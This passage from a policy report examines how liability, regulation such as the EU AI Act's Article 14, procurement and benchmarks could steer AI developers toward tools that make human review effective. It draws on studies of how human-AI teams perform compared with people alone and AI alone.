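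## Liability and rules that require a human decision

Public purchasing reaches only the AI that governments buy or pay for, but legislators and courts can also influence private buyers. They can make buyers pay for harm that their AI causes or forbid them to use it without a person in charge. These rules make unsupervised AI more expensive or illegal, which can create a market for systems that a person can supervise.

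### How a legal rule becomes a price

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims. (The numbers here are made up.) The system costs $1 a claim and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims. Each wrongful refusal costs the claimant $1,000, so the average harm is $20 a claim. The insurer could pay someone to sign each decision unread, which would take 30 cents of their time and catch no errors. A careful review would take $12 of time and catch half the errors. With a good tool that sets out the evidence and points to the doubtful parts, the review would take $8 of time and catch three-quarters.

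The table shows the insurer's cost per claim, including any compensation but not the price of the tool.

| How the insurer decides claims | No rule | Must compensate for every error | Must have a human signature | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $1.00 | $21.00 | Illegal | Illegal |
| AI and an unread signature | $1.30 | $21.30 | $1.30 | $21.30 |
| AI and a careful reviewer | $13.00 | $23.00 | $13.00 | $23.00 |
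| AI and a careful reviewer with a good tool | $9.00 | $14.00 | $9.00 | $14.00 |

Without a rule, the insurer uses AI alone and has no reason to buy the tool. If the insurer must compensate claimants, the tool is worth up to $7 a claim. An insurer with 10 million claims a year would then pay up to $70 million a year for a product that previously had no market, which might persuade a developer to build it. The signature rule alone doesn't create this market, because the insurer buys the 30-cent signature instead.

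In general, careful review pays for itself when

w < s × c × e × H,

where w is the cost of the reviewer's time, s is the share of the harm that the insurer has to pay for, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, e is the AI's error rate and H is the harm from each error. Here the insurer would have to pay for more than 53 per cent of the harm before even a free tool was worth using. Many people who lose money to a wrong decision never find out or never sue, so liability may be too weak to have this effect.

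Liability also encourages firms to use whatever prevents harm at the lowest cost, which may not be a person. If a developer cuts the AI's error rate to 0.5 per cent, using AI alone costs the insurer $6 a claim, including compensation, and the careful reviewer is no longer worth $8. Claimants gain, but reviewers lose their jobs. So liability is mainly a way to get better decisions, and it protects human work only while people are a cost-effective way to catch errors.

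### What fear of harm did to medical scanners

In October 2009, American regulators warned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had set up its scanner wrongly. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles about radiation in medicine. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies how inventors responded. It compares, from 2005 to 2015, eight patent categories for reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 other categories for the same kinds of scanner.

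From 2010, patenting in the average risk-reducing category rose by 1.78 patents a year relative to the other categories. Without the scandal, the average risk-reducing category would have had about 1.63 patents a year, so its patenting more than doubled. Comparisons with other medical technology, such as ultrasound and implants, give smaller increases of 36 to 87 per cent. Companies also applied to sell about 30 per cent more new radiation devices than they otherwise would have.

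Some of the inventions made operators more effective by warning them before an overdose. Others revived a long-neglected way of constructing images that was slower and gave poorer pictures but needed much less radiation. Hospitals carried out fewer high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner, as one would expect if they had become willing to pay more for safety.

No new liability rule caused this. Regulators concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules, and a bill to require certified operators never became law. Hospitals may have feared lawsuits, but patients were also more worried, and regulators took longer to approve new scanners. The study is good evidence that inventors respond when harm becomes more costly to their customers, but it doesn't show how strongly they would respond to a change in the law.

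### When liability makes suppliers leave

Studies of liability itself reach different conclusions. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. They also cite their own earlier finding that medical device patenting fell in states that made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. Doctors who worry less about being sued have less reason to pay for safer devices.

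Medical implants are the main counterexample. Around 1990, a company that made jaw implants went bankrupt, and injured patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied its materials. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that this surge in suppliers' risk greatly reduced the invention of implants but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents. The suppliers had protected themselves by restricting what they sold to implant makers. Lawsuits against device makers can also hold back new products. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that leading companies introduced fewer new devices in categories that attracted lawsuits, even if they were not the ones being sued, though their patenting did not slow down.

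Like those chemical companies, the developer of a general-purpose AI model sells to many industries, and any one risky use may bring in little of its revenue. If courts made it pay for every wrong diagnosis by a product built on its model, it might forbid medical use, and companies making tools for doctors would lose their most important input. A company that makes only medical software can't leave its market as easily, so liability gives it a stronger reason to make its product safer. But if the model's developer bears no liability, it has less reason to fix errors that only it can fix.

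### Standards that existing technology could not meet

A government can also pass a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that no product on sale can meet and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. The best-known example is the American clean air law of 1970, which required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by about 90 per cent within five years. The government later postponed the full standards, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

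Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, compared patents for emission control with the standards the United States set between 1970 and 1998. They found that carmakers and their suppliers responded by inventing and introducing more advanced technology. Every company selling cars in America faced the same standards, so it is hard to know what they would have invented otherwise. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, followed individual firms from 2000 to 2016 and found that fuel economy and emission standards led to more patents for zero-emission cars.

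Vehicle emissions standards worked partly because inspectors can measure exhaust, so a carmaker could not comply by employing someone to certify that it looked clean. A standard for human oversight of AI would need a similar measurement, and the laws passed so far mostly lack one.

### Europe's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to make developers build AI that people can oversee. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) contains the article's current wording.

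Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

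The developer's instructions must describe the oversight measures. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

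The duty on developers could directly affect what they build, because a product without suitable controls would be illegal to sell in Europe. But the Act leaves much to the employer that buys the product, including how many cases each overseer handles, within the developer's instructions. Developers must state how accurate their system is, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of its errors overseers should catch.

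These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains in the adopted text that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

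The amended Act also exempts systems on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly. A developer could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design alone and never have to meet Article 14. Frequent updates would make this difficult for most AI products, but the exemption still rewards developers for keeping an old design. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened a duty on staff training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support their learning.

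### American rules and the White House Accord

California's rules on automated decisions work much like the price in the insurance example. Under regulations the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, a business that uses software alone to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, must notify them beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The business avoids these duties if someone involved in the decision knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The agency gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The definition should exclude a reviewer who signs off without reading the case, but an investigator would have to prove that the reviewer had not really considered it.

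The main recent federal initiative is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on AI safety. In December they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 for internal controls that are meant partly to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

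Auditing is different from having a person decide each case. An auditor might examine a model and its developer's safeguards a few times a year, but would never see an individual loan application that the model refused. The accord may help developers keep control of their own models, but it gives a bank no reason to employ a loan officer or to buy software that would make one more effective. Auditing could help provide that reason, but the auditor would have to visit the bank and check whether its loan officers notice the model's mistakes.

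### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human input. For example, Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

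All these policies assume that people can supervise algorithms. Green reviewed the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests they can't supervise them reliably. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score, for instance, is supposed to notice when the score is wrong, but may have little to go on except the score.

A rule that requires human oversight can make matters worse if the overseer can't do the job. An agency that might have rejected a faulty algorithm can adopt it because a person will be checking. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the decision, even though the official had no real control over it.

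Green concludes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision, not that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The agency would need evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency should not use it, with or without an overseer.

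Green's argument seems right about rules that merely require a person to be present. But much of the research Green relies on concerns fairly simple risk scores, while today's systems can explain a recommendation and answer questions about it. That may help an overseer find mistakes, or it may make the mistakes more persuasive. An employer can't tell which has happened without testing, so Green's demand for evidence still makes sense.

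### Paying for signatures

The insurer in the earlier example shows how a private firm could satisfy a weak rule. It hires people to approve 960 claims each in an eight-hour day, or one every 30 seconds. They can reject the AI's decisions, but anyone who frequently does so falls behind and loses a bonus. Every claim has a human signature, so the insurer would pass an inspection that checked only for signatures.

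The rule has created jobs, but they need no expertise in insurance and would pay little. The insurer now wants more signatures per hour, so developers might build software that lines up the claims, makes the approve button easy to reach and stores proof of every click. A tool that encouraged reviewers to look at the evidence would slow them down, so it would sell badly. The rule has therefore steered invention away from tools that make human judgment more useful.

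A better rule would require four things:

- **Time.** The reviewer can spend as long on a case as it needs, and the employer does not set a quota that makes this impossible.
- **Information.** The reviewer sees the evidence behind the recommendation and has some information that does not come from the AI.
- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can overturn the decision without needing permission or losing pay.
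- **Measured performance.** The employer regularly tests whether reviewers overturn the right decisions.

It is easy to promise that reviewers will have time, information and authority, but hard to check from outside that they do. Testing reviewers is therefore most important, because those who lack any of the three will probably do badly.

The test can't simply count how often reviewers overrule the AI. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. A reviewer who overturned 20 at random would, on average, correct fewer than one wrong decision and spoil nearly 20 right ones. The test has to measure both the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and the share of right decisions that they spoil. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, reviewers do more good than harm only when

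f < c × e/(1 − e),

where f is the share of right decisions they spoil, and c and e are again the share of errors they catch and the AI's error rate. A reviewer who catches half the errors at an error rate of 2 per cent can afford to spoil only about 1 per cent of the right decisions. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the limit falls to 0.25 per cent.

To measure this, the employer could mix known errors into the normal workload, as in the radiology example, and remove them before they affect anyone. With 200 planted errors a year, an insurer whose reviewers catch 75 per cent of errors would usually measure a rate between 69 and 81 per cent. A regulator or an outside auditor should choose the errors, because an insurer would be tempted to choose obvious ones.

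Such a rule would create demand for better tools even if nobody sued. Suppose the law requires the insurer's reviewers to catch 75 per cent of errors, and doing so without a tool takes $25 of a reviewer's time per claim. A tool that cut this to $8 would be worth up to $17 a claim. Developers would compete to help reviewers find mistakes, much as carmakers competed to clean up exhaust.

Reviewers might fail the test even with plenty of time and the best tools. If the AI alone is not good enough either, the regulator should forbid the use, as Green recommends. If the AI alone is very accurate, requiring a person to approve each decision would add cost and perhaps errors. People could still keep control by setting the rules the system follows, hearing appeals and having the power to shut it down, but this would employ far fewer of them.

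## Whether people still improve the decisions of better AI

Governments can fund tools that help people decide, or promise to buy them, but this achieves little if the people using them add nothing to what the AI can do alone. In the radiology commitment described earlier, a product passed only if radiologists using it did better than both radiologists alone and AI alone. Researchers have compared human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone several hundred times, and on average the teams have not outperformed both.

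### How teams compare with their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People using AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out scores are.

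Teams of people and AI beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the studies used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

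If so, better AI should turn many tasks from the first kind into the second. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52, so it is not clearly worse than the earlier result. It also comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are probably well behind today's best.

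Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only an association, but it makes sense. In more than 95 per cent of the older comparisons, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision, which works poorly if the person can't tell good advice from bad.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) shows how this can happen even with experts. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

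The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the estimates were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did help. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates.

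The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight. They also treated it as independent evidence, even though both judgments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient is ill, sees a shadow and raises the odds to 3 to 1. The AI also reports 3 to 1. The combined odds would be 9 to 1 if the AI had independent evidence, but if it has only detected the same shadow, they are still 3 to 1, and a radiologist who believes 9 to 1 is much too sure.

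Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse than having no AI, because the radiologist's belief still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise concludes that the value of AI advice depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's, and on whether the person accounts for that overlap.

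Radiologists would have been worth including in many more cases if they had combined the evidence correctly. As it was, the best policy sent most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Newer systems that can read the clinical history as well as the X-ray may reduce the radiologists' advantage.

### How review can reduce accuracy

Suppose a reviewer checks every answer an AI gives. The reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong answers and mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the right ones. These numbers are illustrative. If a is the AI's accuracy, the accuracy of the pair is

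0.95a + 0.30(1 − a).

| Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 98% | 93.7% |

This reviewer meets the condition for useful review in the insurance example only when the AI's accuracy is below 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. When the AI is 98 per cent accurate, the reviewer overturns 55 of every 1,000 answers, only 6 of which were wrong.

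Reviewers' behaviour also changes as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced AI for finding blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. These results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but they don't show that the radiologists' checks were still catching errors.

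AI can now be far more accurate than people. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases where they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

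The study compares AI with physicians but does not test them as a team. A reviewer like the one above would raise the AI's score from 83 per cent to 84. But physicians who solve only 36 per cent of such cases might overturn more of its correct diagnoses than that reviewer would. If they overturned 10 per cent of the correct diagnoses, the pair would score just under 80 per cent. Only a trial in which physicians work with the system could show whether they improve its diagnoses.

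### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A person who makes an AI's decisions worse on average may still improve some of them. Suppose an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time marks 50 of every 1,000 answers as uncertain, including 14 of its 20 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those 50, correcting about four errors and changing about two right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 98.2 per cent. Reviewing all 1,000 would lower it to 93.7 per cent.

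The reviewer also has 20 times as long for each case. If the extra time doubles the share of errors caught to 60 per cent, accuracy reaches about 98.7 per cent. But this gain depends on how well the AI marks the answers that are likely to be wrong. If the 50 marked answers contained only five errors, the original reviewer would still do more harm than good. Errors in the answers that the AI is confident about also go unreviewed.

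*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this kind of selective review in an online fact-checking experiment. The AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. Following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured V(x), the probability that a person who sees x gives the right answer. If V(x) is lower than the accuracy of following the AI, the AI should decide alone.

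For example, if the AI is 95 per cent sure and people who see its estimate are right only 88 per cent of the time, a person should not decide. If the AI is 55 per cent sure and people are right 70 per cent of the time, a person should. (These percentages are also made up.)

In the experiment, the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest. It was more accurate than full automation, so people did contribute. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the work, since showing people the AI's estimate for their cases made almost no difference. In a second round of the experiment, the accuracy of five policies was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

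The researchers had used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. The best policy still sent some cases to people, though far fewer, and its advantage over full automation became negligible. They did not run a new experiment with people for this estimate. Their participants were also ordinary internet users, and professional fact-checkers who could phone a witness might add more.

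People's time also costs money. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses data on 159 of the radiologists. Choosing case by case between the AI, the radiologist and both together gave better results than using one arrangement for every case, as long as the radiologist's time was assumed to be cheap. As that assumed cost rose, the best policy went back to using the AI alone. A subsidy could make human review cheaper for the hospital, but the radiologist's time would still be as valuable elsewhere.

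### Linked tasks and limited attention

Most of these experiments concern a single decision, while a job usually combines many tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. In its model, overall quality is the product of the quality of each task, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others.

Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker divides the day equally among the tasks they keep. The quality of a task is 0.60 if the worker has a third of a day for it, 0.75 with half a day and 0.90 with a full day. The table gives the quality of the finished job for three levels of AI, again with made-up numbers.

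| Quality of AI at each task | No tasks automated | One automated | Two automated | All three automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the AI is no better than a rushed worker, but automating one task still helps because the worker can take more care over the other two. In the second row, the best arrangement leaves the worker a single task, which is now worth more because everything else depends on it. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise for this reason even as machines take over part of their job. In the third row, the AI does a task better than a worker who gives it full attention, so keeping the worker lowers the quality of the job.

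In this account, AI complements people as long as a person who concentrates on some necessary task still does it better than the AI. The effect also depends on which tasks AI can do. An AI that did two of an aircraft mechanic's three tasks very well might raise the mechanic's pay, but a small improvement at the third could then end the job.

*The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) gives another reason for people and AI to share work. In the model, workers have to spend some of their own time instructing AI and checking its output. AI is worth using only if an hour of supervising it yields more than an hour of doing the same work by hand and the job needs more of that output.

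Suppose each of a lawyer's cases takes an hour of research and an hour of advising the client, so the lawyer finishes four cases in an eight-hour day. With an AI that does three hours' worth of research for each hour of supervision, a case takes 80 minutes and the lawyer finishes six. Even if the research needed no supervision, the lawyer could finish only eight, because each client would still need an hour of the lawyer's advice. Koren and colleagues find that, within a certain range of AI ability, workers use AI for part of their time and do the rest of the work themselves. Above that range, they spend the whole day supervising.

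This model assumes that AI always needs supervision, so it always includes a worker. It also covers a single worker in a fixed job, so it does not show how many lawyers a firm would employ if each could finish 50 per cent more cases. Both accounts explain why people might remain useful for a long time, without showing that they must.

### From 2.5 to 41 per cent

In February 2026, Acemoglu and his co-authors argued that AI was better suited to collaboration than to automation. Their argument relied on the claim that an autonomous system has to be nearly flawless. The evidence on autonomous work has changed quickly since then.

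The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of two other leading models.

An AI agent that fails on most projects can still save a client money if the client can recognise its failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, trying the AI costs almost nothing and checking its work costs $10. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying the AI first costs $205 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 per cent, it costs about $127.

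The argument from February is still reasonable for work in which mistakes are dangerous or hard to see, such as aircraft maintenance, but it is much weaker for work that a client can inspect and reject. The index also has no test of freelancers working with the same AI, so it does not show whether the two together would have done better. Freelancers would be a valuable complement to the agent if they could fix most of the failed projects in an hour, but that would need testing.

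### Choosing what to measure

AI developers use benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) to decide what to improve and to show customers how good their models are. Most benchmarks test AI working alone. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers the field towards replacing people. They want developers to also report how well people perform with their models.

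Suppose one medical AI diagnoses 92 per cent of cases correctly alone and 91 per cent with a doctor. Another gets 86 per cent alone, but it explains clearly why a diagnosis might be wrong and reaches 94 per cent with a doctor. The first would rank higher on an ordinary leaderboard, which scores the AI alone, but the second would lead if the leaderboard scored doctor and AI together. To do well on that kind of leaderboard, a developer would have to learn what doctors overlook and when they trust the AI too much.

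In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both the radiology and fact-checking studies, suggested building such a tool by training AI to focus on information that people are not already using. This would reduce the overlap that misled the radiologists. The AI might score lower on its own than one trained to use everything, so developers judged on that score have little reason to try this approach.

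Governments can therefore use the choice of benchmark to influence developers fairly cheaply. They could pay for a public test of teams from their research budgets, or require the scores when they buy AI. It is unclear how strongly developers would respond, because Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives but give no estimate like those for wages and patents.

Researchers have proposed experiments that would start with software. Participants would fix real problems in open-source programs, and the researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work to AI and return to it later. They would record how many problems each group solved and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and afterwards to find out whether using it had improved their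 skills.

Tests with people are slow, and their results depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues would use cheap tests of AI alone for screening, simulated users for quick experiments, and real participants for products close to release. They acknowledge that simulated users probably show less fatigue and bias than real people. A developer who relied on simulated users could build an assistant that works well with simulated doctors but less well with real ones.

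A team score can also mislead. If an AI is right 97 per cent of the time, users who approve everything it suggests will get an excellent team score without improving any decisions. If the benchmark instead rewarded only the team's improvement over the AI alone, developers could score well by making the AI perform worse on its own, like the supplier in the radiology example. A useful benchmark would publish separate scores for the person, the AI and the team, along with how often people caught the AI's mistakes.

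### When redistribution becomes the better policy

Even if AI still needs people, their work may become less valuable. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government that cares about workers should try to influence invention and when it should just redistribute income. Steering matters because taxes and transfers have costs and political limits. If redistribution cost nothing, the government could let inventors maximise output and then share the proceeds.

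An earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), gives the condition for a planner who cannot transfer income at all. A small innovation is desirable if it raises the pay of people to whom an extra dollar matters most by enough to outweigh any losses to others. In symbols, the condition is

Σᵢ θᵢ × uᵢ′(cᵢ) × (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ) > 0.

Here θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to person i, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the benefit that person gets from an extra dollar. ℓᵢ lists the labour and capital the person supplies, and F_ℓA is the innovation's effect on what each earns. The last part of the formula is therefore the person's gain or loss in dollars.

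Suppose an innovation gives the owner of a company $100 and costs a worker $40, and that a dollar is worth three times as much to the worker. If the planner weighs their welfare equally, the net benefit is 100 − 3 × 40 = −20, so the planner would reject the innovation even though it adds $60 to total income. But if the government could take $50 from the owner and deliver $40 of it to the worker, the worker would lose nothing and the owner would still gain $50, so the innovation would be worth having. If more than 60 per cent of the money were lost in the transfer, the government could not fully compensate the worker even by taking the owner's entire $100. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable when social safety nets are less efficient.

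The condition does not automatically favour intelligent assistants. The 2021 draft gives ride-hailing as an example of a technology that probably made workers more productive but lowered their pay. It also warns that people might become less skilled if they come to depend on the assistants' instructions.

As technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more worthwhile and then, past a threshold, less so. Workers become poorer, so each dollar they gain matters more, but their wages also shrink, so a given percentage increase brings them fewer dollars.

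A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose a policy raises wages by 5 per cent, each worker also receives $10,000 a year in public support, and the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's income.

| Yearly wage | Gain from a 5% rise | Value of each extra dollar | Benefit of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
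| $10,000 | $500 | 6.3 | 1.56 |
| $2,000 | $100 | 17.4 | 0.87 |

The last two columns are relative to the first row. At a wage of $2,000, an extra $1,000 of public support would give the worker ten times as much as the 5 per cent rise. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that beyond the threshold, policy should shift towards redistribution, and any remaining steering should aim increasingly at people's wellbeing and less at making their labour productive.

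The theory does not predict when the threshold will be reached, and governments would find it hard to recognise in advance. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's account of this research for general readers, recommends steering AI towards tools that help workers while also building new sources of income, such as public stakes in AI companies or a universal payment that grows with income from capital. Steering would give governments more time to build these. This seems sensible, because a country that waited for wages to collapse before planning how to replace them would have waited too long. But the extra time would be less useful if AI improved faster than expected.

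### Accuracy and authority

People may reasonably want to keep control of a decision even if they make it less accurate. Accuracy is a good guide only when everyone agrees on the right answer. Even if an AI could predict almost perfectly how many years each patient would live with a donated kidney, someone would still have to decide whether the kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most years or the one who has waited longest. The people who choose that rule need authority over the system's goal, but they don't have to question each prediction.

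Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. A patient who is refused a kidney may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can reconsider the refusal and can lose their job for acting badly. That person must be able to change the outcome, but does not have to repeat the AI's work on every case.

The AI may also have faults that nobody has found. An accuracy of 98 per cent applies only to the cases tested, and an update could make the AI misread scans from a brand of scanner that the test did not include. If many hospitals use the same model, they will all start making the same mistake at once, which is unlikely with thousands of separate doctors.

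This is a good reason for people to watch the system, but a weaker one for having them approve every case. The reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of right answers adds 43 wrong decisions per 1,000 in normal times. If a hidden fault cut the AI's accuracy to 50 per cent, the same reviewer would prevent 125 wrong decisions per 1,000. On accuracy alone, reviewing every case would therefore be worthwhile only if such a severe fault were present more than a quarter of the time.

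Checking a sample takes much less work. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers examine 200 of them at random. They report objections to a second team instead of overturning decisions themselves, so their mistaken objections do little harm. On a normal day, they would object to about 11 decisions. With the fault, they would object to about 35, which would give someone with the authority to stop the system good reason to do so that day. A fault that affected only a few patients would take longer to find, and reviewers might never find it if all their information came from the AI.

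The reviewers also have to stay skilled enough to object. A radiologist who has approved an AI system's findings for ten years may no longer be able to read a difficult scan without it. A hospital could have its radiologists read some scans unaided each week, and run the AI only after they had recorded their answers. The patients would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would learn whether its radiologists could still read scans on their own.

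## Why frontier AI developers may not respond

Even where a person still improves an AI's decisions, taxes, grants and purchasing can produce better tools for that person only if developers respond to these policies. Carmakers, drug companies and makers of farm machinery did respond. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, differ from the maker of a lettuce harvester because their products have many uses and they expect to automate the whole economy. Their products can also cross borders as computer files.

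### One model for both uses

The AMT Assistant and the Aviation Maintenance Automator could run on the same general-purpose model, so policy might have no separate assistive technology to favour. Acemoglu and colleagues say that Amazon Flex and Empowerment Companion, the assistant for custodial workers, differ in the intention behind them, but a tax office can't audit intentions.

But the model is only part of a product's cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the Assistant costs $5 a repair, of which $2 pays for the model and $3 for screens, exercises and safeguards designed for technicians. A subsidy that halves the price of the model cuts the Assistant's cost by $1 a repair, and does the same for an Automator that uses the model just as much. A grant that halves the cost of the parts designed for technicians cuts the Assistant's cost by $1.50 a repair and doesn't change the Automator's.

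The table shows how companies could design some of these parts differently around the same model.

| Part of the product | Design that uses the technician's judgment | Design that bypasses it | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The technician records a diagnosis before seeing the software's | The software shows the next step and a button to confirm it | Company that makes the tool |
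| Training goal | The model earns rewards for improving the technician's diagnosis | The model earns rewards for finishing without help | Developer of the model |
| Permissions | The software can draft a work order but not approve the repair | The software orders parts and approves the repair | Employer |
| Uncertainty reports | The technician sees how often similar diagnoses were wrong | The technician sees one answer | Both companies |
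| Stopping controls | The technician can pause the software, see what it has done and undo it | Only a remote administrator can stop it | Company that makes the tool |

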